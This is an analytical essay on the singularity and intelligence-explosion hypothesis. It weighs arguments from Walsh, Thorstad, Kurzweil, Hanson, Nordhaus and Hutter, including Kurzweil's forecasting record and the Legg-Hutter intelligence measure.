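Almost everyone in the debate agrees that growth must end somewhere, so the important question is whether it would end near the human level or far above it. The limits of present chips make endless growth unlikely and may also slow the next few steps, but they are little evidence of where growth would end. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits human-level intelligence on far less power than a data centre uses.

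### Walsh's argument from computational complexity

Toby Walsh looked for limits in mathematics instead. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he gave six arguments that a singularity is possible but unlikely. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions one of them, in which Walsh asks why the human level should be the special threshold at which rapid self-improvement begins. Roman Yampolskiy answered all six in *The Singularity May Be Near* and came to similar conclusions, though he thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did.

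One of the six is about computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems, the work grows so quickly that even exponentially faster computers make little progress. Other problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case, however fast it runs.

The standard example of a hard problem is 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether any choice of values for a set of true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. A computer that tries them all must become twice as fast to handle one more variable, and about a thousand times as fast to handle ten more. Exponential growth in speed therefore brings only linear growth in the size of the problems it can solve.

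Methods faster than trying every possibility have existed for decades, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst-case running time of any algorithm for 3-SAT must still grow exponentially. In October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published a refutation of its own. There is an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential.

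This weakens Walsh's argument but does not defeat it. If computers get exponentially faster, the size of the problems they can solve can now, in principle, grow faster than linearly. How much faster depends on the algorithm. Suppose, for illustration, that solving a problem with *n* variables took 2 to the power of the square root of *n* steps. A computer that could manage 900 variables would then reach 961 when its speed doubled, instead of 901. But a thousandfold gain in speed would only take it from 900 to about 1,600. A new algorithm may also be faster only on problems far larger than anyone needs to solve.

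The larger question of whether P equals NP is still open. P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, *n*. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists have long expected, 3-SAT is not in P, and the number of steps needed to solve it will eventually outgrow every fixed power of *n*. Undecidable problems remain undecidable.

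A more serious weakness in Walsh's argument is that complexity theory mostly concerns exact solutions in the worst case, which people can't find either. Perfect chess on ever larger boards provably takes more than polynomial time, yet programs have beaten the best human players for decades without playing perfectly. Designing a better AI system likewise doesn't require a perfect design. Complexity theory does show that some tasks would remain out of reach of any machine, but that makes an intelligence explosion unlikely only if improving AI is one of them, and nobody has shown that it is.

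The refutation is also relevant to Thorstad's suggestion about bottlenecks, that little room for improvement remains if algorithms are already close to the best possible. Computer scientists had studied 3-SAT for half a century, and many had wrongly assumed that its known algorithms were close to optimal. This is a reason not to assume that old methods are nearly as good as they can be, though it isn't evidence that AI training methods have as much room for improvement.

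### Does intelligence keep up with computing power?

The last of Thorstad's five reasons is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but he doubts anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence lags this far behind, exponential growth in intelligence would need super-exponential growth in hardware, and hyperbolic growth would need hardware to grow even faster.

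He anticipates the reply that these are poor measures of intelligence, and invites defenders to supply better ones that show consistent exponential gains. But whether a gain counts as linear can depend on the units. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. So a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, though neither scale is the true measure of intelligence.

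The evidence from games therefore cannot show that intelligence grows slowly in any absolute sense. It does raise a problem for Chalmers and Bostrom, who both need a scale on which "10% more intelligent" means something and cannot simply use transistor counts. So the fifth reason better supports the claim that a singularity is unproven than the claim that it is unlikely. AI's progress at AI research would be more relevant evidence than its chess rating.

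### Turing and Moore's law

Thorstad next examines the evidence Chalmers and Bostrom offer for sustained growth. He calls Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person the observational argument, and objects that it is local because it covers only one moment, at the very start of computing, when the easiest improvements had not yet been made. A sceptic can agree that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later.

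Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. Chalmers might answer by talking only about design ability, as he does when he replaces intelligence with the capacity G. Thorstad thinks the example would still fail, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines had any design ability, and Turing's achievements suggest that he had much more of it than an average person. These objections seem decisive against the example. They leave the proportionality thesis without its main support, and therefore unproven, but they are not evidence that it is false.

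Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance came from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He asked readers to suppose that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software, while the effort to improve it stays constant. On those assumptions, recalcitrance falls as capacity rises, as in the first column of the table above. Thorstad replies that both assumptions are historically false. Intelligence did not double along with the hardware, and by the end of the period each hardware doubling took eighteen times as much research as at the start. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

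The second half of this reply is weaker than it appears, because Thorstad's eighteen-fold figure is the increase in effort per doubling, while Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort per unit of improvement. From 1971 to 2014, doubling every two years raised the number of transistors on a chip about three million times. By 2014, eighteen times the effort was therefore adding about three million times as many transistors a year, so the effort per added transistor had fallen by a factor of more than 160,000. Measured in transistors, recalcitrance fell almost as steeply as Bostrom supposed.

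Whether this history shows recalcitrance falling or rising depends on how one measures intelligence. If intelligence rises in proportion to the number of transistors, Bostrom's example holds even after correcting for the growth in research effort. If it rises by a fixed amount with each doubling, as Elo ratings roughly do, then eighteen times the effort produced the same yearly gain in intelligence, and recalcitrance rose eighteen-fold. Thorstad is right that Bostrom has not shown recalcitrance to be falling, but Thorstad has not shown that it is rising either.

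### A weaker hypothesis

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson (2025) defend the singularity hypothesis in *Rebooting the Singularity*, which is half philosophical and half empirical. The philosophical half distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, which makes demanding assumptions about growth, from a weak version that requires much less. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, and that the arguments for it are much more forceful and the objections much less compelling.

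The last claim looks right for most of Thorstad's reasons. Small losses of research productivity become large over many rounds of self-improvement, but the weak version may need only a few rounds. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He can still say that nobody has proved there will be even a short burst of rapid progress, but predicting one is no longer such an extraordinary claim.

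Thorstad dismissed talk of a "weak singularity hypothesis" in an interview recorded in October 2025 for Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, without naming Kirk-Giannini and Davidson. He said people now claim only that AI will keep improving until it reaches human-level general intelligence, without accelerating growth or machines orders of magnitude beyond humans. He called this backpedalling. Until recently, he said, everyone had agreed that a singularity involved accelerating growth and a break in history, and the weaker hypothesis is "an entirely different claim" that needs its own discussion.

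He has a point about the label. Bostrom and Chalmers discussed machines far beyond the human level, so a critic who refutes that bold claim shouldn't be told that nobody meant it. But the modest reading isn't new. The "explosive" development that Good described in 1962 did not require any particular rate of acceleration. Several years of AI progress in a few months would matter whatever people call it, even if growth then levelled off.

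Readers of the paper disagree about what would count as a singularity. In the discussion under his summary, Harris suspected that some people have in mind AI that can do most economically useful work, while others mean AI that could overpower all of humanity. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed an intermediate threshold, an economy that grows more than tenfold in a decade. The abstract of a talk titled *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable" but considers rapid self-improvement that matters for safety still credible. Thorstad's arguments fit that view better than they fit his remark that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial, because they cast doubt on growth through many orders of magnitude but leave a shorter and smaller explosion as an open empirical question.

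## Kurzweil's forecast and other extrapolations from history

Ray Kurzweil mostly argues from history. He collects data on past technology, fits a curve to them and extends the curve. He forecasts human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045, and these dates make the forecast testable. Enough of the dates in his earlier predictions have passed to compare those predictions with what happened.

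### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats biological evolution and technology as one process that speeds itself up. Each stage produces better methods for creating the next, so progress is exponential. Success also attracts money and effort, so the rate of exponential growth rises too. Any given method eventually runs out of potential, but another replaces it.

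Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, plotted by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966. By 2001, he wrote, it was doubling every year.

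When the doubling time keeps shrinking like this, growth can be doubly exponential, as in Ord's example of super-exponential growth that never becomes infinite. Kurzweil knew that slightly different assumptions lead to a mathematical singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that infinite knowledge was hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and that the data fitted a double exponential.

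### From cheap computing to 2029 and 2045

The forecast takes several further steps:

1. Reproducing what every region of the human brain does would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil uses the higher figure to be cautious.
2. On the curve he fitted in 2005, $1,000 buys that much computing around 2023.
3. Hardware needs software. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, expected scientists to work out the principles behind the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years.
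4. An AI should therefore be able to pass a demanding Turing test, by conversing in text so well that judges can't tell it from a human, by 2029.
5. Computing continues to get cheaper. Around 2049, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as ten billion human brains.

Large errors in the first step hardly matter if the curve is right. Simulating every neuron and connection in more detail would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times more, but the curve reaches that level just eight or nine years later.

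The last step leads to Kurzweil's best-known claim, that machine intelligence will be billions of times more powerful than human intelligence before the middle of the century. In 2005 the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on computing. At the 2049 price, that sum would buy a billion times the capacity of all human brains. For 2045, the formula gives about a fortieth as much computing per dollar as for 2049, so 2045 is a rough date rather than a calculated one.

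The shape of the curve gives no reason to choose 2045 either. In 2001 Kurzweil described the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth. The writer Kevin Kelly objected that an exponential has no such phase, and in his 2006 reply Kurzweil agreed that it "looks the same everywhere" and that the singularity is not a discrete event. 2045 is when he expects the effects to become overwhelming. Yet in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he again wrote that the world had entered the "sharply steepening part" of the curve.

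The 2024 book keeps both dates and the law. In it, Kurzweil predicts that by 2045 people will have expanded their minds "many millions-fold" by connecting their brains to layers of artificial neurons in the cloud. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives the same dates, 2029 and 2045, but quotes him as predicting a billion-fold gain. Kurzweil's singularity is thus a merger of people with machines rather than machines surpassing people. Since he expects self-improving AI in the 2030s, an intelligence explosion in Good's sense would presumably come before his singularity.

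### The forecast and the record

| Forecast | Year made | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law ends by 2019 | 2001 | Wrong: chipmakers still fit more transistors on a chip, though progress is slower |
| $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023 | 2005 | Missed by a factor of about twenty |
| Scientists understand the principles of all brain regions by about 2026 | 2006 | Not close |
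| AI passes a demanding Turing test by 2029 | 1999 | Open, and plausible |
| Singularity around 2045 | 2005 | Open |

By Kurzweil's own figures, hardware has fallen short of his forecast. In the 2024 book he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, a doubling every 16 months. His 2005 formula implied a gain of about 220,000 times over the same period, with the doubling time falling from 14 months to 11. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 at $1,599, provides about 4 × 10¹⁴ low-precision calculations per second for each $1,000, roughly a twenty-fifth of the forecast.

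Less selective measurements show slower progress than Kurzweil's. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI studied 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow only about 150-fold in 18 years. Kurzweil's figures probably show faster growth partly because he plots the best machine of each period, while Epoch fitted a trend to many chips and counted only calculations at a fixed precision.

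Growth in computing per dollar has therefore been impressive but not doubly exponential, at least since 2005. If the doubling time stays at 16 months, $1,000 will not buy the capacity of ten billion brains until the early 2070s, and a trillion dollars spent in 2045 will buy about 500 times the capacity of all human brains, not a billion times. The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress* (2008) made an even bolder forecast of another billionfold gain per dollar within 25 years, which would require a doubling every ten months. At 16 months, the gain would be about 440,000-fold.

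The forecast for 2029 has done much better. When Kurzweil first made it in 1999, many observers thought machines would never pass such a test. AI systems now outperform most people at programming and mathematics, and by 2024 he could joke that he was "technically in the slow-timelines camp". He deserves credit for this, though companies made up for expensive computing by spending far more on it, and they did not first work out how the brain functions. He was right about the broader idea that cheap computing would make neural networks practical.

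Kurzweil's other predictions have a mixed record. He judged 86% of his predictions for 2009 to be correct or essentially correct, but volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong rated only a little over 40% as true or weakly true. In a similar exercise for his 2019 predictions, volunteers judged more than half to be clearly false. Many of those predictions concerned how people would use technology, which depends on habits and laws as well as prices.

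### Did Kurzweil choose the data to fit?

Kurzweil also plots major events in evolution and history, such as the first cells, the first humans and the invention of printing, and finds that the gaps between them get steadily shorter. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2007), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber noted a similar pattern, with the gaps shrinking towards zero around 2040. But he suspected the pattern might only reflect how people remember the past. If they give the last decade as much memory as the century before it, and that century as much as the previous thousand years, history will always seem to speed up towards the present.

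Kurzweil answered the charge of selection by plotting fifteen lists of events from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. This shows that he didn't invent the pattern, but it doesn't rule out the bias Schmidhuber described, which everyone who compiles such a list may share. Kelly pointed out that the chart measures time backwards from the present on a logarithmic scale, so its line runs towards "now" whenever someone draws it. A historian in 1600 could have produced a similar chart that pointed to 1600. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil agreed that it isn't valid to extend the line into the future, and said the chart's only purpose was to show that change has accelerated, though it may not show this either if Schmidhuber is right.

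The data on computing are much better, since they are plotted against calendar dates and anyone can check a machine's speed and price. The more serious criticism here comes from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had compiled some of the historical events that Kurzweil used. Modis argued that natural growth follows S-curves, which look exponential at first but then flatten. Kurzweil accepts this for each technology, but expects a new technology to start another S-curve whenever an old one flattens. That happened with relays, vacuum tubes and transistors, which is evidence that a successor to today's chips may appear, but not that it will appear by the time their progress slows.

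The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, argues that Kurzweil's reasoning leads to absurdity. Kurzweil holds that the twentieth century achieved as much as twenty years would at the pace of 2000. In Bess's account, Kurzweil expects the same amount of progress again in fourteen years, then in seven, and so on. If the time really halved at every step, infinitely many centuries' worth of progress would fit into the 28 years before 2028. But Kurzweil's usual rule is that the pace doubles every decade. Under that rule, the successive periods last about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They resemble a halving series at first, but they shrink more and more slowly, and their total grows without limit. Bess's objection therefore refutes the halving series but not Kurzweil's usual rule.

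### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. In the passages that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, they mainly argue that as scientists understand a natural system better, they need more specialised knowledge to make further progress, and their theories become more complicated. They called this the "complexity brake". Neuroscience advances irregularly, through unpredictable insights and years of slow laboratory work, and they saw no sign of the acceleration that Kurzweil's timetable required.

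AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these likely by 2045. They also thought a map of the brain's connections would not be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports that they compared such a map to a complete diagram of a bird's structure, which does not show how the bird works.

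Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the 2005 book. One of these is that the brain's design must be far simpler than the brain itself, because the design is in the genome, which Kurzweil estimates at 30 to 100 million bytes after compression. An ordinary computer can easily store that much. The brain looks complicated because growth repeats simple patterns many times.

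This is a good argument that the brain's design is finite and fairly compact, but a compact design can still be very hard to understand. Biologists have had the human genome for over twenty years and cannot work out from it how the brain works. Allen and Greaves have so far been right about neuroscience. Scientists finished mapping the connections of an adult fruit fly's brain only in 2024, and a human brain has several hundred thousand times as many neurons.

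They were less right about AI. The language models of 2026 belong to their third category, software created from scratch. Engineers specified how the models would learn, and the models acquired their abilities through training. The complexity brake slows people who must understand a system before they can build it, and machine learning partly removes that requirement. The brake may return if further progress depends on understanding why the models work.

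Kurzweil's critics also accuse him of equating computing power with intelligence. This is unfair to his forecast for 2029, because he treats hardware and software as separate requirements, but it does apply to his claims about 2045. He gets the billionfold gain by multiplying a price by a budget, so it is a forecast of how many calculations machines will perform. As with Vinge's fast-thinking dog, more calculations need not mean much more intelligence.

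### The day the population was to become infinite

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* titled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

As the year approaches 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, the denominator approaches zero and the predicted population approaches infinity. Since the exponent is almost 1, each doubling takes about half the time that remains. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and that under this formula it should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

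| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For its first three decades the forecast was, if anything, too low. The actual population fell below the curve only in the mid-1990s, but the growth rate had fallen below the formula's prediction about twenty years earlier. The formula predicted that the rate would rise from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990, but it peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then declined. Anyone who tracked only total population would have thought the model was doing well long after the process behind it had changed.

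That process was a feedback loop. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that people who communicate can work together to overcome natural limits, so a larger population grows faster. As Ord describes it, a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer supported a similar idea, finding that the population growth rate had been roughly proportional to the size of the population over the last million years. More people had more ideas, and the resulting technology could feed more people. The loop broke when richer and better-educated parents chose to have fewer children, even though technology continued to improve. Women had about five children on average in 1960 and have a little over two today.

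Von Foerster's paper was not quite as naive as its title suggests. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, adds that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold the population down. So the formula was partly a warning, which proved correct, that the trend could not last.

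A trend with no known cause can show that something unusual has been happening, and it often gives a good short-term forecast. It can't show how long the pattern will last, because curves with very different futures may fit the same past equally well. To judge that, a forecaster has to know what causes the trend and whether that cause will continue. In human populations, greater wealth stopped leading to faster growth when people chose to have smaller families. The equivalent link might hold for AI, because a company that earns more from AI can buy more chips. Two thousand years of population data can't settle whether it will, because that depends on what causes AI growth.

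### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a series of exponential growth modes, each much faster than the last, instead of one accelerating curve. In his fit, output doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting era and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles about every six years under industry. Each mode increased output by a factor of a few hundred before the next took over.

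The world economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 150 times faster again under industry. If a new mode of growth brought a similar jump, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson concluded that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode might arrive within the next century, and he has since proposed machine intelligence as the most likely cause.

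Hanson's pattern is only weak evidence about future growth, because it rests on two transitions and the figures for early output are little more than guesses based on population. The fit also does not explain what starts a new growth mode. It is mainly useful as a reply to people who consider a sudden jump in growth absurd, because on Hanson's reading this has already happened twice. It also shows how little the data constrain forecasts, because a single hyperbola and a series of exponentials describe much the same history, but only the hyperbola reaches infinity in a finite time.

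### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus described how a rapid fall in the price of computing could accelerate economic growth, and asked what evidence would show that this was happening. The outcome depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, above all human labour. If they can do so easily, businesses use more and more computers, capital takes a growing share of income, and growth accelerates. If not, the tasks that still need people become bottlenecks.

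An approaching singularity should show up in economic statistics well before it arrives. For example, productivity growth should be rising, and so should the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Consumers should also be spending a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest.

Most of the tests came out negative, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Productivity growth had slowed, and consumers were not shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices were falling fastest. Capital's share of income had risen, as the theory requires, but so slowly that a singularity would still be roughly a century away.

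His approach improves on curve-fitting because he specifies in advance what would count as evidence, and other economists can repeat the tests as new data arrive. But his data end before the language models of the 2020s, and they describe whole economies. An intelligence explosion driven by software could begin inside a few AI companies and advance far before it visibly affected national productivity or wages.

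## Hutter's analysis of whether intelligence can explode

In his 2012 paper, Marcus Hutter asked what it would mean for intelligence itself to explode, who would be able to tell, and whether an explosion that neither participants nor bystanders noticed would count as one. He agreed with nearly all of Chalmers's analysis but wanted a definition of intelligence, which Chalmers had done without.

### What insiders and outsiders would notice

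Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs in a simulated world. At first the programs might be emulated human brains in something like the online world Second Life. He calls them *insiders*, and the biological humans who watch from the physical world *outsiders*. The insiders design better computers, factories in the physical world build them, and the simulation runs on more and more computing power.

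For a while, outsiders would see the insiders speed up and perhaps become more intelligent. The outsiders could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind, and eventually their equipment could no longer keep up. The insiders could send slow explanations, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount. Connecting the brain to a computer would help only until the computer did almost all the thinking, at which point the outsider would in effect have become an insider.

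Hutter adds an argument from information theory. Compression removes predictable patterns from data to save space, so perfectly compressed data look like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decompress them. An advanced digital society would have good reasons to compress its data, so outsiders might soon see only noise.

This argument is convincing if the insiders keep to themselves. But checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, and people already use computers to check AI-written proofs that few of them could have found. If the insiders sent out working cures and correct proofs, outsiders would have good evidence of their intelligence without understanding how they thought.

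The insiders might notice even less if the extra computing power sped up their whole world, minds and surroundings alike, by a factor of a million. Their clocks would speed up as much as their thoughts, so a day would still feel like a day, although it would take less than a tenth of a second outside. They would see a difference only if they could view the physical world, where everything would seem to have slowed down.

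If computing speed rose hyperbolically, the insiders would live through an endless future while only a finite time passed outside. Hutter compares this to a black hole in reverse. An astronaut who falls into a black hole reaches the centre in a finite time by their own clock, while a distant observer would wait forever to see them cross the edge.

### More speed and more individuals

Since a uniform speedup changes nothing from the inside, Hutter considers what happens if only part of the world speeds up:

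| What speeds up | What the agent gains | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and surroundings equally | Nothing, by its own clock | – |
| Only the agent | More time to think about each observation | The information it has |
| Only the surroundings | More information for each decision | Its capacity to process information |

AI research in the physical world is closest to the second row. Programs can think faster, but many experiments would still take just as long. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, lists this among the basic limits on superintelligence. Faster computers don't speed up living organisms or economies, and researchers can't always simulate them precisely enough to avoid waiting for real results.

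Hutter also asks whether one program is more intelligent than another if it gives exactly the same answers sooner. He is inclined to say no, but admits that speed and intelligence are hard to separate. Many programs give better answers when they have more time, as a chess program does when it looks more moves ahead. Speed can therefore produce intelligence, but only if the program uses it well. On difficult learning problems, many programs stop improving long before they reach the best possible answer.

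The extra computing power could instead run more insiders. Each would have no more capacity than before, so individual intelligence would stay limited. A larger society might still invent things faster, and might become more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But Hutter doubted that this would continue without limit, and saw no clear link between the number of people who take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

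Hutter also thought an intelligence explosion was implausible with fixed computing power, even if algorithms improved. He gave almost no argument for this, and it is now one of the main points in dispute because algorithms have improved so much independently of hardware. His case that speed differs from intelligence is much stronger than his case that intelligence needs ever more hardware.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

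To say what would have to explode, Hutter relies on a definition from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. A program or a person can be an agent.
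- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on a particular general-purpose computer, called the reference machine.
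- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because intelligent reasoners prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees the series 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but then gives 58, which would count as a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

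A made-up example with only three environments shows how the measure works:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Score** | | | **0.20** | **0.59** |

The specialist is perfect in environment C but scores only a third as much as the generalist. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would likewise score very low, because it could only play chess.

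### AIXI and the upper bound

No agent can get a total reward above 1 in any environment, and the weights of all the environments sum to at most 1, so no score can exceed 1. The real maximum is a little lower because some environments conflict. One might give a high reward only if the agent first goes left, and another only if it first goes right. An agent that doesn't yet know which environment it is in will sometimes choose wrongly, however intelligent it is.

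The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. It chooses each action in four steps:

1. Take every environment that a computer could simulate, and discard those that conflict with what has happened so far.
2. Weight the remaining environments by their simplicity.
3. Work out the total reward to expect, averaged over these environments, from every possible plan of action.
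4. Take the first action of the best plan, observe the result and start again.

AIXI learns through the first step. As Hutter explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), it rejects a possible environment as soon as that environment is inconsistent with its experience. AIXI starts with no specific knowledge, so Genewein and colleagues compare it to a method for training language models rather than to an already trained model.

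If Υ measures intelligence, then intelligence has a maximum. Hutter notes that, taken at face value, this makes an intelligence explosion impossible, but he then explains why people should not take it that way.

### How a change of scale can create an explosion

Hutter begins with a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe. A perfect strategy exists, most people can learn it, and nothing can play better. Computers in this world could become a billion times faster without becoming more intelligent.

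Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. But there are so many lines that no real computer could do this, so programs can keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it. Hutter gives perfect play an intelligence of 1 and supposes that at each time *t* before 1, the best program has intelligence *t*. Its intelligence rises steadily and nothing explodes. He then measures the same programs by 1/(1 − intelligence):

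| Time | Intelligence | Rescaled intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

The rescaled figures go to infinity at time 1, although the programs and their ranking are unchanged. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible because a program at 0.501 seems only slightly better than one at 0.5. He considers the infinity in the last column a mathematical singularity without a real intelligence explosion.

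The second scale has a practical use, even though it looks artificial. If a system does each task correctly with probability *p*, its first mistake comes on average at task number 1/(1 − *p*). That is around the hundredth task for a system that is 99% reliable, and around the thousandth for one that is 99.9% reliable. Engineers use a similar figure, the mean time between failures, and a company that wants to leave an AI system unattended may care more about that figure than about the percentage.

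In his 2026 paper, Ord uses the example of the mean time between failures, which can go to infinity on a particular date, though this means only that reliability has reached 100%. He compares it to an early mathematical description of black holes in which a quantity became infinite at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from their choice of coordinates and not from the black hole. Ord makes the same point about the time horizon, a popular measure of the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

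Elo is a logarithmic scale, so switching from the odds of winning to Elo can turn an exponential into a straight line. But Ord points out that when a quantity grows without limit, its logarithm does too. Switching to Elo therefore cannot remove an infinity, unlike switching from failure times to percentages.

Some claims about an intelligence explosion do not depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Changing the scale keeps every system in the same order, so it can't affect whether a machine outperforms every human or when it first does so. It also can't affect the claim that AI will reach in six months a level it would otherwise have reached in five years, although that comparison requires a forecast of the slower path. Claims that do depend on the scale include "10% more intelligent", "a thousand times more intelligent" and "growing exponentially". A forecaster who makes one of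 these claims has to say what the numbers measure and why that matters.

### How far humans are from the bound

Hutter writes that if humans score far below the maximum, machines could rise so far above them that people would experience it as an explosion. If humans are already close to the maximum, even machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent but still comprehensible. In 2007, Legg and Hutter left open how close humans are to the maximum. They thought people would do well in very simple environments, but that the human brain might be too specialised for input from the human senses to do well in many others.

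Hutter wrote in 2012 that humans may already be nearly optimal at achieving their goals, and added, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out." Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more than worms, and he saw no good reason why the series should stop at humans, even among biological creatures. He expected much more intelligent machines to be possible, but found it unclear whether the result would count as an "intelligence explosion".

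Overall, Hutter thought this century might see a technological explosion that deserves to be called a singularity, in the form of a simulated society with hyperbolically growing computing power. This would have to be a speed explosion, but it might not be an intelligence explosion.

Even if people are close to the maximum, a small advantage could matter a great deal. Hutter compares this to a race in which a fraction of a second decides who wins everything. The same is true of long tasks. If a project has 500 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds less than 1% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds about 61% of the time.

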